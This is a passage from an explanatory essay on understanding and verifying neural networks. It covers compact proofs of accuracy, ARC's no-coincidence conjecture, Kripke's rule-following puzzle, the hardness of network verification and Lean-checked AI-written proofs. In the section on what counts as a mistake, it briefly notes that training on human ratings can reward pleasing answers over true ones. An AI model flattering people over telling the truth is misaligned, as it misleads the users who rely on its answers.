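Even a written step that affects the model's answer describes the calculation only coarsely. If changing the 15 in "6 + 9 = 15" to 16 changes the answer, then that line is a real intermediate stage, and the written lines together may be an effective procedure that the model is following. But each line gives only a result, and it would read the same whether the pass that produced the 15 used a lookup table, a set of circles or a few dozen rules of thumb.

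## What a program description of a network leaves out

People who know the thirty rules for dividing by 3 can prove that the rules always give the right answer, explain why, and find the line where a pupil went wrong. A program extracted from a network lets researchers do some of these things at best, and a full list of weights lets them do almost none.

### Short proofs and weak guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how good an explanation of a network is by turning it into a proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists.

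All of them work in much the same way. An attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. For the list 10, 12, 11, 3, the head puts about 73% of its attention on 12, 21% on 11 and 6% on 10, so 12 gets the highest score.

This explanation is short and nearly true, but it isn't enough to infer that the networks are right 99.92% of the time. Gross and colleagues therefore devised calculations that take a network's weights and return a number, and proved that the network's true accuracy is always at least that number. Most of such a proof is the calculation itself, so they measured the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

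| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Time for a clerk at one operation a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 4.5 million years |
| Try only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 1 year |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million | 24 days |

The first proof requires no understanding of how the network works. It treats the network as a lookup table with 64 scores for each list, which makes about a billion numbers. The second relies on the fact that attention takes averages. Roughly, if the network picks 12 both when the places that can vary hold only 10s and when they hold only 11s, it will also pick 12 when they hold a mixture of the two. The third proof groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them. It leaves only about 8,000 numbers unexplained, but its guarantee is much weaker.

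The network gets 99.92% of lists right, but the short proof guarantees only that it gets at least 70% right.

Some of the loss comes from examining parts of the network separately. Suppose two parts contribute to the right answer's score. For some lists the first contributes 0 and the second 10, and for all others the first contributes 10 and the second 0. The total is always 10, but someone who knows only the minimum of each part can guarantee a total of only 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking minimums. Without that step, the third guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

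Small unexplained errors do more damage when they pass through several steps. The attention scores come from multiplying four tables of numbers. The product is very close to one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, in which attention rises with the size of the number. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. A worst-case limit can also be far too large when errors add up over many units. The 10,000 random errors of 0.01 in the earlier example typically add up to about 1, but anyone who can't prove that they mostly cancel has to allow for 100.

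Better explanations do help, since among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks whose attention came closer to the single pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing explanations from any source, because it accounts for both accuracy and simplicity. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof was about three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of such networks had given no useful guarantee.

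These are still tiny networks with exactly defined tasks. Gross and colleagues suspect that in larger ones there is often no short, readable reason why errors don't build up. They suggest estimating how errors normally combine instead of allowing for the worst case. That would give up certainty and require an explanation of which assumptions about the errors are reasonable.

### Why the network succeeds

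Testing a network on every list establishes its exact accuracy but doesn't explain it. In a preprint, Olivia Guest, Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel argue that people do understand neural networks, since people built them, know what they are for, and know which function they are meant to approximate. The blogger kripken replies that this covers the goal and the arithmetic but leaves out the algorithm in between, which also matters. For example, a player who knows that a chess program looks only three moves ahead can prepare a threat that takes four, but someone given only the program's full code would first have to find that limit in it.

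The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparent outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for explanations of networks' behaviour, likewise expects there to be a reason for a trained network's low error, because a network with random weights does far worse.

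The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) makes the principle exact by proposing a conjecture about circuits instead of networks. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. A random circuit should therefore have about 1,000 such inputs, and the chance that it has none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

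According to the conjecture, there is a checking program that reads a circuit and a string of advice, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the program accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as the explanation. It can be weaker than a proof, because the program may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. If the program had to reject every such circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a short certificate lets someone check a "yes" answer quickly, and coNP is the corresponding class for "no" answers.

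The principle doesn't require a reason for everything unusual. ARC's Jacob Hilton points out that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur for no reason, so only an excess over that number needs an explanation.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took a first step in extending the conjecture from circuits to neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a striking pattern might not be much of a coincidence. Networks whose units compute max(0, x) don't qualify, since their outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer. Subtracting about 0.4 from each unit's result, which makes the average zero, solves this for very wide networks. The rare property in their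 version is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They would take its truth as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and its falsehood as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. Because their networks have random weights, neither result would settle the question for trained networks.

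Even if the conjecture is true, its explanations may be of little use to a reader. An explanation of polynomial length can still be very long. ARC expects the advice to be about as long as the circuit, apart from logarithmic factors, so the advice for a network with 7 billion weights could run to billions of symbols. ARC wants explanations that computers can use, for instance to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, and says it isn't looking for ones that people can understand.

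ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. In 2026 ARC still treated the principle as a bet. Its executive director wrote in *Returning to ARC* that good explanations very likely exist for all computational phenomena, but gave less than even odds that finding them for networks is feasible. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but nobody can derive the rate from its weights.

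The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced a more concrete goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025) and has pursued it since. It wants to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as well as one could by running the network on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that this works for simple layered networks with random weights. The method follows the statistics of the activations from one layer to the next and beats sampling for most settings of the weights. Trained networks have structure that makes such estimates fail, so the method would need to be given information about that structure. There are far fewer results for this case. The post says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag".

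Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals practically nothing about how it works. A person could still follow the code line by line and get every output right. Ordinary training doesn't scramble networks on purpose, but this shows that having all the instructions doesn't guarantee a feasible way to find the reason behind them. ARC plans to watch the structure form during training instead of searching for it afterwards.

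### What counts as a mistake

A written procedure determines what counts as a mistake in carrying it out. If the rule gives a remainder of 1 and a pupil writes 2, the pupil has made a mistake, even if a second slip makes the final answer correct.

In his 1950 article, Turing distinguished two kinds of error in machines. Errors of functioning are faults that make a machine behave differently than it was designed to. Errors of conclusion, such as printing a false equation, can occur only when someone attaches a meaning to the output. A network is a fixed piece of arithmetic, so it cannot break down, although the chip running it can. Its mistakes are therefore errors of conclusion, which depend on what its outputs are supposed to mean.

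The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that it is surprisingly hard to say what settles this, even for a person. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defined another operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the person's past answers fit both plus and quus. The person works out 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant quus, so the answer should have been 5. Recalling an instruction such as "put the two heaps together and count" doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Asking what the person would have said doesn't help either, because people are also inclined to make mistakes and would die before finishing a long enough sum.

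Only half of this puzzle remains for a trained network. The weights and the rules of arithmetic determine what it will answer to 68 + 57, or to any other input it accepts, but not whether the answer is right. For example, the network that learned to divide by 3 from 4,000 numbers can be said to make mistakes only if it is supposed to compute division.

Training doesn't supply the standard, because the training program compared the network's outputs with correct quotients for only 4,000 numbers. Infinitely many functions agree with division on those numbers and differ from it elsewhere, just as quus agrees with plus below 57. The program that generated the examples would go on producing correct quotients for new numbers, but then we would have to ask what sets the standard for that program. Seiller points out that nothing in the text of the textbook version of Euclid's algorithm fixes that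 "mod" has its usual meaning, or even that x and y are whole numbers.

"It divides" may be the best summary of the network's behaviour because division is much simpler than division with a scattering of exceptions, but that doesn't make the exceptions mistakes. Kripke considered a similar appeal to simplicity in the case of people, and answered that simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses but can't show what fact the hypotheses are about.

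The designers' purpose better explains what makes a network's output a mistake. People already divide, check one another's results and agree on corrections, and Kripke thought that talk of following a rule rests on nothing more than a shared practice of this kind. Someone who builds a network for use in that practice can fairly call a wrong quotient a mistake. Kripke similarly held that the designer's intentions determine what counts as a malfunction in a calculating machine. This works well for arithmetic, but the standard then comes from the people who use the network, so no description of the network alone will contain it.

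Language models are harder because the training objective can differ from the designers' purpose. During the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. If a text contains the misspelling "seperate", predicting the correct spelling counts as an error, even though the designers want correct spelling. Later training on people's ratings adds a third standard, since raters sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one.

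A network's purpose also covers only its results. Qiu and colleagues' division network was supposed to produce correct quotients, but nobody had decided how its units should produce them. If a program extracted from the network follows different steps, the program is wrong when used as a description, but the network is wrong when the program is used as a specification. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a shopper's list and the list of a detective who follows the shopper. If both lists have butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper bought the wrong item and the detective recorded the wrong one. Huang and colleagues' three-line program for finding the most frequent letter outscored the network it came from, so it is better for the task but a slightly inaccurate record of the network.

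### Checking one finite network

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, concerns properties of the function that a program computes, such as whether it divides correctly. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no effective procedure can determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't rule out establishing the property for a particular network.

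The proof uses the halting function. For any Turing machine, we can write a program that first runs the machine and then, if it halts, performs long division. This program divides correctly if and only if the machine halts. A procedure that could recognise all correct division programs would therefore also determine which Turing machines halt, and no procedure can do that.

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but not one that works for a particular program. A network with a limit on its input size always finishes and has finitely many possible inputs, so someone could in principle try them all. Gross and colleagues did this with their lists of four numbers. The theorem does apply to AI agents with unlimited memory as a class, because they can simulate any Turing machine.

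In practice, the obstacle is the number of cases. With lists of 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10³⁶ to try. In networks whose units compute max(0, x), each unit either outputs zero or passes its total on unchanged, so one can check each pattern of zero and nonzero units instead of each input. For a given pattern, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input that produces the pattern leads to a forbidden output. This works even for continuous inputs, but a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

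Nobody knows a method that avoids this explosion for every network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking such networks is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in NP. Their proof turns logical formulas into networks. Take the condition "a or b or not c", where each letter is 0 for false or 1 for true. The unit

u = max(0, c − a − b)

is 1 if a, b and c break the condition and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit for each condition in a long list can add up the results, so its output is the number of broken conditions. A few more units penalise inputs between 0 and 1. Finding out whether the output can ever be 0 is then the same as finding out whether all the conditions can hold together, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

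The worst-case running time of such problems is less clear than it used to be. Researchers had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which this kind of problem takes exponential time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI released a disproof in October 2026. That leaves room for faster methods, but a polynomial-time method would show that P = NP, which is still an open problem. The hardness result also concerns the worst networks anyone could construct, and trained ones may be easier.

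Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 units. It could prove, for example, that the score for "no danger" stays below a certain value whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Later verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they mostly prove the narrower claim that no small change to one particular image alters its label. Each image needs a separate proof. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to make networks misclassify images that a verifier had certified as safe from such changes.

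To prove that a chatbot never gives a harmful reply, someone would first have to define "harmful reply" precisely enough for a verifier to use.

### Checking the answer instead

If an answer is easy to check, nobody needs to know how the network found it. Multiplying 32768 by 4 confirms that 131072 ÷ 4 is 32768, whether the network used long division, a shortcut on the last digits or a guess.

AI-written proofs are the most impressive example. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, which for a table of four numbers a, b, c and d are ad − bc and ad + bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, but the proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications is comparably fast for the permanent. NDTV's *Claude Claims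 Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's 70-page paper credits an internal research version of Claude as its author.

Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Lean's fairly small core program compares each step of a proof with fixed rules of logic. A person could do the same by rote, given enough time, so the check is an effective procedure even though nobody can describe how Claude found the proof. The core program could contain a mistake, but independent programs can repeat the check, and Root.cz reports that Anthropic's proof has passed three of them.

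The check covers only the statement in the Lean files. A person still has to read that statement and judge whether it means what the paper claims, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluids. In October a team led by Anders Hansen showed that the Lean code and the accompanying paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, so the result probably stands, but the check doesn't show that the argument in the paper is correct.

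A successful check also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain systems of equations, also has a Lean version. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz describes the write-up as not especially readable for mathematicians in an announcement reproduced by Scott Aaronson in *Podcast about the Topic*.

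This approach requires an exact definition of a correct answer and a practical way to recognise one. Mathematics and much of programming can provide both, but advice, summaries and most conversation provide neither. Each check also covers only one output. For the network that learned from 4,000 numbers, someone could multiply each quotient by 3 and confirm that the original number exceeds the result by 0, 1 or 2. This would catch every wrong quotient, but the network would still fail to give a usable answer about one time in forty, and earlier checks would not show which number it would fail on next.
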